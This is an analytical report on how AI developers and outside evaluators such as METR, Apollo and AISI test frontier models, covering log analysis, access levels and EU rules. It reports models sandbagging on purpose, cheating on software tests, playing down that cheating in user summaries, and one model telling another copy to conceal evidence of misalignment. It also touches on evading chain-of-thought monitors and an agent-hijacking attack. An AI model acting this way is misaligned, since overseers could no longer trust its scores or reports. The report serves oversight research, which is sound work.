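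Direct evidence that a longer testing window changed a published result is hard to find. Ideally, one team would record its conclusions about a model after a week, keep working for another month, and publish both sets. The closest case is AISI's auditing game, where training on the hacking exercises raised Oak's score only after the blue team had run out of time. But Oak was built to underperform, and more time would have helped much less without permission to fine-tune.

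A short testing window did little obvious harm when METR evaluated GPT-4.5. After a week, METR placed the model between GPT-4o and o1, which was consistent with OpenAI's own results. A preliminary evaluation can be enough to place an ordinary new model among older ones, but it is less likely to reveal a skill that existing tests don't cover. Agreement with the developer is weak evidence against such a skill if both sides could have missed it.

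With a longer testing window, the developer may have to delay a release and assign staff to support the evaluators. The results can also be less relevant. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model may change significantly in the last 20 business days before release, so an evaluator who starts early may test a version that customers never get. An evaluator who waits for the final checkpoint avoids that problem but may have only days for testing.

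## Do both sides learn the same thing from the same log?

A developer and an outsider can draw different conclusions from the same log because the developer knows things the log doesn't contain, such as how it trained the model, how the model did in internal tests and what went wrong when staff used it. The outsider's copy of the log may also lack the raw chain of thought. Even an evaluator who gets much of this information may be unable to produce a reliable score. METR had unusually wide access when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, but its estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours.

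### What a log contains

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides a log into inputs, execution and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, the scaffold's settings and any system prompt. They come from the benchmark, the scaffold and the model provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct exactly what the model saw. The execution section records each reply, tool call and error message, often with the model's reasoning. The outputs are the final submission and its grade, ideally with the grader's instructions and decision.

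Anyone with a complete log can find many faults in a test. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the airline tasks in tau-bench, counting a task as solved only if the model succeeded in all five attempts. They looked for tasks that almost every model failed and tasks on which stronger models did worse than weaker ones. Two language models then read the logs and official answers, without seeing the grades, and judged whether each result should have passed. The researchers checked these judgments by hand and concluded that 25 of the 50 tasks were faulty.

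Leaving out those tasks raised the average score from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that the models solved only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks in all five attempts. Removing tasks that models usually fail raises the score whether or not the tasks are faulty, so the result depends on the manual checks being right. If they were, a developer and an outsider with the same harness would have agreed on a score that was about half what it should have been.

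A shared harness can also inflate both sides' scores. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found from its logs that one of tau-bench's official scaffolds included benchmark tasks among the examples it showed the model.

### Explaining a success or a failure

Some explanations for a result are harder for an outsider to check than others:

| Possible explanation | Evidence in the log | What an outsider may lack |
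|---|---|---|
| Success by recalling the answer | The model gives details of the task before working on it | The training data |
| Success by cheating | The model reads hidden files or exploits the scorer | Reasoning that shows whether it meant to cheat |
| Failure through inability | Repeated wrong approaches, although the tools work | Internal results from a better setup |
| Failure through refusal | The model declines, or stops working without explanation | The safeguards' decisions, or a version that does not refuse |
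| Failure through sandbagging | Reasoning about scoring low on purpose | The raw chain of thought |
| Failure through a faulty test | Tool errors, missing files or a correct answer marked wrong | Usually nothing, if the outsider ran the test |

Sandbagging is especially hard to recognise from answers alone. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that a good score on physics questions would lead to a penalty, and that "we should intentionally answer incorrectly". To a reader who couldn't see that reasoning, its wrong answers would have looked like ignorance of physics. In another case, o3 considered underperforming but then answered honestly, so its score gave no sign that it had considered this.

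A model's own account of its work is a poor substitute for its reasoning. The UK's AISI gave Sol machine-learning tasks and told it to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Sol often said in its chain of thought that its strategy was cheating, but played this down or left it out in its summaries for the user. AISI also found that automated monitors were much less reliable for Sol when they could see only its actions, but remained effective when they could read its reasoning, especially the raw text rather than a summary.

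Unequal access to reasoning also makes models harder to compare. AISI could read Sol's full chain of thought but not GPT-5.5's or GPT-5.4's. If it had found more suspicious reasoning in Sol, that could have been just because AISI had more of Sol's reasoning to read.

The chain of thought can mislead too. In some of OpenAI's tests, Sol's reasoning included a plan to disclose a tool failure, but its final answer presented unverified work as finished. A monitor that read only the reasoning missed these cases. A model might also disguise its reasoning, though Sol cannot yet control its reasoning text well. When OpenAI told models to follow rules such as avoiding certain words in their reasoning, Sol complied in 1.3% of chains of thought about 5,000 tokens long, and GPT-5.5 in 0.4%.

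### When a model recognises the test

A model's reasoning can change the meaning of a good result, as in Apollo Research's evaluation of GPT-5.5. Apollo put the model in situations where a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its abilities or block its release. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5, sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities. GPT-5.5 did not underperform, and on one test where it had a reason to score below 50%, it scored 99.6%, according to OpenAI's system card for the model.

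But in 52% of the samples where GPT-5.5 had that incentive, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment. In some samples, it identified the test as one for sandbagging. Without the incentive, the figure was 0%, so the incentive probably led GPT-5.5 to recognise the test. GPT-5.5 may have had no tendency to sandbag, or it may have answered well because it knew what Apollo was looking for. An evaluator without access to the reasoning would have seen only the 99.6%.

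OpenAI has given Apollo and METR access to reasoning traces since GPT-5, but the traces can still be read in more than one way. In Apollo's tests of Sol, 16% of samples mentioned being in an alignment test, compared with 43% for a GPT-5.5 checkpoint. OpenAI cautions that the lower rate could mean either that Sol was less aware of being tested or that its awareness was less visible.

A model's training history can help readers interpret its logs. OpenAI measured how often Sol reasoned about grading or monitoring at earlier and later points in training, because such reasoning may become harder to read as training continues. On some evaluations the rate fell significantly, while on others it was low throughout. A consistently low rate is more reassuring, since a fall could mean that the model still reasons about grading or monitoring but no longer writes it down. An outsider with only the final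 checkpoint can't tell whether a low rate fell during training or was always low.

### METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had access to Sol's raw chain of thought for its June evaluation, along with the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version and the guide to setting up Codex. OpenAI also provided updated answers to key claims from METR's pilot risk questionnaire, scores from other benchmarks, and reports of incidents inside the company.

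METR ran Sol on its software tasks with a ReAct scaffold. METR counted an attempt as cheating if Sol exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with that scaffold.

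METR normally counts cheating as failure. For Sol, it also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

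The estimates differ so much because of the way METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths, and the time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A curve of this kind has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β),

where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, H is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

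Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves 6 honestly, cheats in 8 and fails in 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the cheating attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β fixed at 0.6, those rates imply time horizons of about 4, 16 and 66 hours. METR fits the curve to all its tasks, so β would change too, but the example shows how a few disputed attempts at long tasks can greatly change the estimated time horizon.

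As with refusals, none of the three rules measures exactly what the model can do. Discarding the attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR also considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite are that long. METR would have had little data in the relevant range even if Sol had never cheated. It concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities.

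Wider access could not have fixed this. METR could already read the reasoning behind the attempts, but it lacked an agreed way to score them and enough long tasks that are hard to cheat on. OpenAI would have faced the same difficulty if it had run METR's tasks itself. Using METR's usual rule, both would have arrived at roughly 11 hours, but their agreement would not have made the number reliable.

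METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on the other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, which suggested Sol was not far beyond existing models. METR's conclusion therefore depended partly on the developer's evidence where its own measurement had failed.

OpenAI had trained Sol to be more persistent and thought this might explain the cheating, because the model could keep pursuing a task outside the permitted limits. In OpenAI's simulations of internal coding work, Sol took more actions that were seriously unwanted than GPT-5.5 did, which fits that explanation. METR could see the cheating in its logs, but it would need to know much more about the training to test the explanation.

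The rate of cheating also depends on the test. METR thinks the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect it. In AISI's cyber evaluations, Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples and GPT-5.5 in 15%.

### How much review changes the result

According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when people checked the model's apparent successes for cheating.

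The choice of scoring rule appears to matter more for newer models. Counting cheating as success produced an estimate about 1.4 times the corrected one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, about 2.2 times for GPT-5.4, and at least 24 times for Sol. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Sol's ratio is so large partly because its estimates go beyond the range the tasks can measure. Still, a developer who publishes the first automated score and an outsider who reviews the logs could report very different results from identical runs.

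### What METR learned from OpenAI's incident reports

METR learned from OpenAI's incident reports about behaviour that its own tests might not have revealed. In some incidents, Sol tried to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and disclosed such behaviour, because more dangerous tendencies would probably become known too.

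That reassurance depends on OpenAI's monitoring continuing to work. If a future model showed much less bad behaviour, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR believes an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### What an evaluator may publish

METR evaluated Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post about the evaluation. METR's earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max includes a notice of the same terms.

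METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would review the evaluation for confidential information and intellectual property, but would not decide what METR could conclude about safety. METR says the review did not lead it to change its conclusions or tone, or to make any other changes it considered problematic. It could freely publish the parts of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

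OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR still supports this kind of testing, and thinks it reasonable for developers to share technical secrets with evaluators on condition that the evaluators keep them confidential.

Under these terms, more confidential information can improve an evaluator's judgment, but the developer could then block publication of a larger share of that judgment. METR's conclusion about Sol was broadly reassuring, and nobody outside METR and OpenAI can know whether an alarming one would have been published in full. Nothing in METR's account suggests that OpenAI suppressed anything.

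Readers may also see an outside evaluation only through the developer's summary. OpenAI's system card says that METR did not consider its time-horizon result robust, but omits all three estimates. However, the card includes the percentages on test awareness from Apollo Research's evaluation of Sol, while Apollo's own *Scheming research* gives only a one-sentence finding.

Publishing the logs would let other researchers check an evaluator's decisions. Kirgis and colleagues expect developers and benchmark makers to object that this could leak test answers, trade secrets or private data. They propose removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest. A second team could then check whether METR was right about each of Sol's attempts that it classified as cheating.

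## Which agreements and rules try to equalize access, and how far do they reach?

The strongest rule on access is an EU regulation that took effect in August 2026. It lets the European Commission demand the same access to a model that the developer's employees have, but only for itself and the experts it appoints. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research still depend on voluntary standards and whatever access developers agree to by contract. In November, OpenAI signed agreements that let four outside evaluators examine some of its internal models and records. The agreements provide less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

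### What the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models, the versatile models behind chatbots and agents, and appoint independent experts to do so. The Act is vague about access, mentioning only APIs and other technical means such as source code. A draft regulation of March 2026 was much more specific, with a list that included model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and every level of access that a provider gives its employees. Uuk (2026) welcomed this list in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks.

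The final version, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), keeps all of these. The Commission adopted it on 20 July, and it entered into force on 10 August. To get employee-level access, the Commission has to issue a decision that specifies what it wants, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation.

These powers cover most of the inputs that a shared harness leaves unequal. With access to the weights, the Commission could fine-tune a model, although Article 2, which governs access, doesn't mention fine-tuning. It can also set minimum requirements for speed and throughput, so a provider couldn't delay a large test with rate limits. Article 2 doesn't settle who pays for the computing.

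Uuk had asked the Commission to make clear that it could demand access to the model both before and after the developer adds safeguards. Article 2 doesn't say this explicitly, but it bars technical constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation", and safeguards that block the test tasks could well count. If the provider's staff use a helpful-only version, employee-level access would presumably include it.

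Uuk also wanted longer evaluations for riskier and more complex models. Article 2 provides for a deadline for the developer to grant access but sets no minimum length for the evaluation, so the Commission can give its experts plenty of time or very little.

The Commission can also require a provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Uuk points out that a provider that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them.

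The Commission's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August. It can now run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The regulation would give independent evaluators such as METR or Epoch AI access only if the Commission appointed them.

### The Code of Practice and its 20 business days

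The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also covers the outside evaluators that developers bring in, but it is voluntary. Companies sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed.

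Signatories of the Code agree to give evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues tried to define what that requires. The Code's clearest figure is for time, with at least 20 business days considered appropriate for most evaluations. Those four weeks are about as long as METR had with GPT-5 and far longer than most known testing periods. After OpenAI signed the Code, Apollo had only three days to test GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't prove a breach, since the benchmark doesn't cover every evaluation, but it suggests that four weeks has not become routine.

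The Code is less clear about model versions. For monitoring after release, signatories must give outside evaluators the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with the chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues infer that the same probably applies before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. This reading is reasonable, but a developer could dispute it. Evaluators should also get the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results where relevant.

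Charnock and colleagues also describe AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. It calls for "sufficient technical access" for the evaluation at hand, and for information such as system prompts, internal results and known vulnerabilities. It recommends fine-tuning access when the developer's customers can fine-tune the model. But neither AEF-1 nor the Code specifies when an evaluator needs each kind of access.

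Governments have also published guidance for evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK and the US. Such guidance may make evaluators' methods more consistent, but it can't oblige a developer to give them anything.

### Three proposed levels of access

To make "appropriate" more concrete, Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level adds to the one before.

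| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Pre-release queries, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, classifiers on or off | System prompt, dual-use topics in the training data, performance of the safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Unfiltered fine-tuning, log-probabilities, sampling settings, classifier responses | Methods behind the developer's own test results | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
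| AL3 | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective | Contents of the training data, full internal reports, design of the developer's scaffold | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Log-probabilities show how likely the model considered each token it wrote. Gradients show how small changes to the model's weights would affect its performance.

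Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum the Code requires and AL2 is "clearly within reach" for developers today. Even AL1, which combines a helpful-only version with four weeks of testing, is more than evaluators usually get. Whether the Code requires AL1 depends on their reading of it, which they acknowledge is open to interpretation.

The design of the developer's scaffold appears only at AL3, because it may contain valuable trade secrets. A developer can therefore share an open-source harness with everyone while keeping its best internal scaffold private. The developer and third parties would then run the same code in the shared test, but the developer would still know how to get more out of the model.

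More of one kind of access can partly make up for less of another. Log-probabilities, for example, let an evaluator estimate a model's behaviour from fewer samples, which helps when time is short. But some gaps in access are much harder to fill. A behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger is very difficult to find by sending prompts, even for someone who has seen the full training data.

Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. The first level matches the best of current practice. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither the third nor the fourth level is feasible yet.

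### OpenAI's guidance and the Codex baseline

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook concentrates on the harness instead. OpenAI now gives evaluators specific advice on how to get the best performance from its models. It also asks anyone testing capability to use Codex as a "common floor", which means running at least one baseline through the agentic interface that customers are likely to use. Testing only through a stripped-down interface could understate the performance an ordinary customer gets.

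A rule that sets only a minimum leaves evaluators free to try a better harness, and they sometimes need to. METR's own scaffold gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a much longer time horizon than OpenAI's Codex harness did. OpenAI thinks a custom harness for each model and task would be ideal but considers this impractical for now.

The playbook also suggests Codex as a harness for comparing different companies' models. This use is harder to justify because OpenAI develops its models to work with Codex, and a harness can suit one model much better than another. OpenAI also accepts a set of standard harnesses, chosen in advance to get reasonable performance from every model. That would be fairer, especially if the set included each developer's own scaffold.

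OpenAI also wants evaluation reports to disclose the model, safeguards, reasoning setting, number of attempts, tokens, time and cost. With those details, a reader could see, for example, if a developer had used ten times as many tokens as an outside evaluator. The playbook contains no general commitment to give outside evaluators as many tokens as the developer, or a minimum testing period.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

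The European Commission's *Call for participants* defines embedded evaluation as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. In September, Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators on roughly these terms, and on 12 September Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

At the end of that month, both companies signed a White House document along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The signatories agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). NPR describes these steps as voluntary and notes that evaluators still have no uniform rules to rely on when dealing with much more powerful companies.

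Publication rights soon became a point of dispute. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had wanted evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

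Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. In September, it had named Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but said it was still working out what evaluators could see and how they would report. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new evaluator, its right to approve Faculty's reports will be hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise.

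OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list of what evaluators may receive, depending on their task. The list includes model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff.

The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes many of the terms. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and both sides plan about eight more weeks of work in early 2027. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models,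 mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is much more time than Apollo had with Astra, and OpenAI has also agreed to supply Apollo and Transluce with the computing power they need. But the work focuses on alignment and safeguards, so it may do little to settle disputes over capability scores.

It also falls short of employee-level access, since OpenAI offers only "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can speak to, and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical feasibility. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the terms cited in the article come from the companies' own announcements. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assignment is narrower than the broad survey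 of misalignment METR had proposed in October.

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called the agreements a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had seen auditors negotiate for small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised far more. The three aren't neutral observers, but the published terms support their main point.

Apollo's publication terms are better than those METR had when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could have blocked any METR conclusion that depended on confidential information. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something,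 Apollo can disclose the refusal.

The EU has not yet settled how embedded evaluation should work. The European Commission has invited experts to a workshop in January 2027 to discuss what access evaluators should have, how long they should stay, and when a company may redact or delay their reports.

### The measures side by side

| Kind | Measure | Who has to follow it | Inputs it can equalize | Main gap |
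|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU Regulation 2026/1755 | Providers, when the Commission requests access | Model version, fine-tuning through the weights, throughput, information | Covers only the Commission and its experts, with no minimum testing time |
| Voluntary standard | EU Code of Practice | Companies that signed it | Model version, time, information | "Appropriate" access is open to interpretation |
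| Voluntary standard | AEF-1 | Companies and evaluators that adopt it | Model access, information, fine-tuning where customers have it | Leaves "sufficient" access to judgment |
| Company promise | OpenAI's evaluator guidance | OpenAI | Harness, elicitation advice, reasoning traces | No general promise on testing time or budget |
| Company promise | Embedded evaluation | OpenAI and Anthropic, on terms they negotiate | Checkpoints, information, time, some computing | Each contract has its own scope and publication terms |
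| Company promise | White House document | Six companies, voluntarily | Some form of outside assessment | No uniform rules for evaluators |
| Proposal | AL1 to AL3 | Nobody | Model version, fine-tuning, time, information | Token budget is not one of its dimensions |
| Proposal | AI Assurance Levels | Nobody | Model access and information | The two highest levels are not yet feasible |

Governments can also make voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes such agreements with both institutes. Under these agreements, CAISI has had early access to a product, but other evaluators aren't entitled to the same access.

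### Why developers limit access

Developers' strongest objection to giving evaluators deeper access is the risk of theft. An evaluator with log-probabilities can estimate a model's size and parts of its design, and one with activations and gradients may be able to reconstruct some of its weights. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the weights on the developer's servers and either giving evaluators the tools they need through an API or having them work at the developer's offices.

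Trade secrets are harder to contain because people remember what they have seen, so an evaluator that works for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed assigning employees to watch embedded teams and barring evaluators at one lab from working at another at the same time. Such a ban could limit who is available to test models, because only a few organisations do this work and the best-known ones test models from several developers. Reuters also notes that the information companies most want to protect is sometimes what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

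Other industries manage similar risks with document rooms, escorts, temporary accounts, and records of every file a visitor opens. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to a few members of an audit team, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system analyse or summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly.

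Better access to documents is of limited use if nobody has time to read them, and AI summaries would need careful checking. After the Hugging Face breach, two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, complained that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

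Newer technical methods don't yet equalize access. A secure enclave is a protected computing environment that lets someone run an analysis without seeing the underlying data, but it still requires all parties to be online at once. Charnock and colleagues think such tools need to become more efficient before companies can rely on them for large models.

Safeguards for a developer's secrets can also conflict with an evaluator's confidentiality. Logging every action helps a company detect theft but may reveal the evaluator's private test tasks. The EU gives priority to the Commission's confidentiality by letting it switch off logging when necessary. A private evaluator has to negotiate its own protection, perhaps by having a third party hold the logs and open them only after a suspected leak.

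A developer worried about misuse of a helpful-only model can restrict and log its use, but that concern does not justify giving an evaluator fewer tokens or less time on harmless tasks.

Providing access takes staff time, since someone has to set it up, answer questions and supervise visitors. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms, so that companies don't have to negotiate every evaluation from scratch. Access can also increase in stages, with AL1 for a minor update and deeper access for a model much more capable than the last.

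Developers see value in outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry group, says it adds expertise and independence. But the report presents outside assessments as a complement to companies' own, for use "where appropriate", which leaves much of the decision to the companies.

### Equal access without losing independence

An evaluator that adopts the developer's harness and advice will often get higher scores, but it may also repeat the developer's mistakes. Suppose a developer's setup has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous skill. If the evaluator copies that setup exactly, the chance that both miss the skill stays close to 30%. If the evaluator builds its own setup with the same 30% chance of missing it, and the two fail independently, the chance that both miss it falls to 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. In practice the figure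 would be between the two, because evaluators and developers use many of the same ideas.

CAISI chose its own method for testing ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. OpenAI gave CAISI early access, which helped its team understand the system. CAISI later found two new vulnerabilities that at first seemed impossible to exploit because of OpenAI's security measures. By combining them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, CAISI got past those measures about half the time.

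Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria instead of only checking the ones a company has selected. This matters most for tests of behaviour, where AISI used its own scenarios and found a problem with Astra that OpenAI's test had missed.

Working closely with a developer can also affect an evaluator's eligibility for official work. When the European Commission appoints an expert, it must take into account any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but METR, Apollo and Transluce, which have some of the most relevant experience, all have recent agreements with OpenAI. Because there are so few qualified evaluators, Uuk proposed letting people with recent industry ties serve freely until August 2028 and applying stricter rules after that.

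For capability tests, an evaluator can run both the developer's recommended setup and its own. If the model scores much higher with the developer's setup, the evaluator has probably been under-eliciting it, although the evaluator should check that the setup contains nothing tailored to the test. If the model scores higher with the evaluator's setup, the developer may be underestimating it. Similar scores make it less likely that either setup is limiting the model's performance, but both could share a weakness.

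The evaluator should publish both results, as ARC Prize did for Astra, because reporting only the higher one biases the result slightly upward. If two setups are equally good and each score has a standard error of 3 points, the higher score will be about 1.7 points too high on average.

Running a full test on two setups is expensive, but running part of it on the second setup can still catch a large problem. If a test has 100 tasks, with six attempts at each and a cost of $10 per attempt, the main run costs $6,000, and trying the second setup on 30 randomly chosen tasks adds $1,800. A difference of up to about 10 points on those 30 tasks could be due to chance, so this check would reveal a seriously unsuitable harness but not a slightly worse one.

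Ideally, the evaluator would finish its own setup and record its results before reading the developer's advice, so that the advice couldn't narrow what it tried. But with only three days of access, an evaluator would probably have time for only one setup and choose the developer's, because it would be ready to run.
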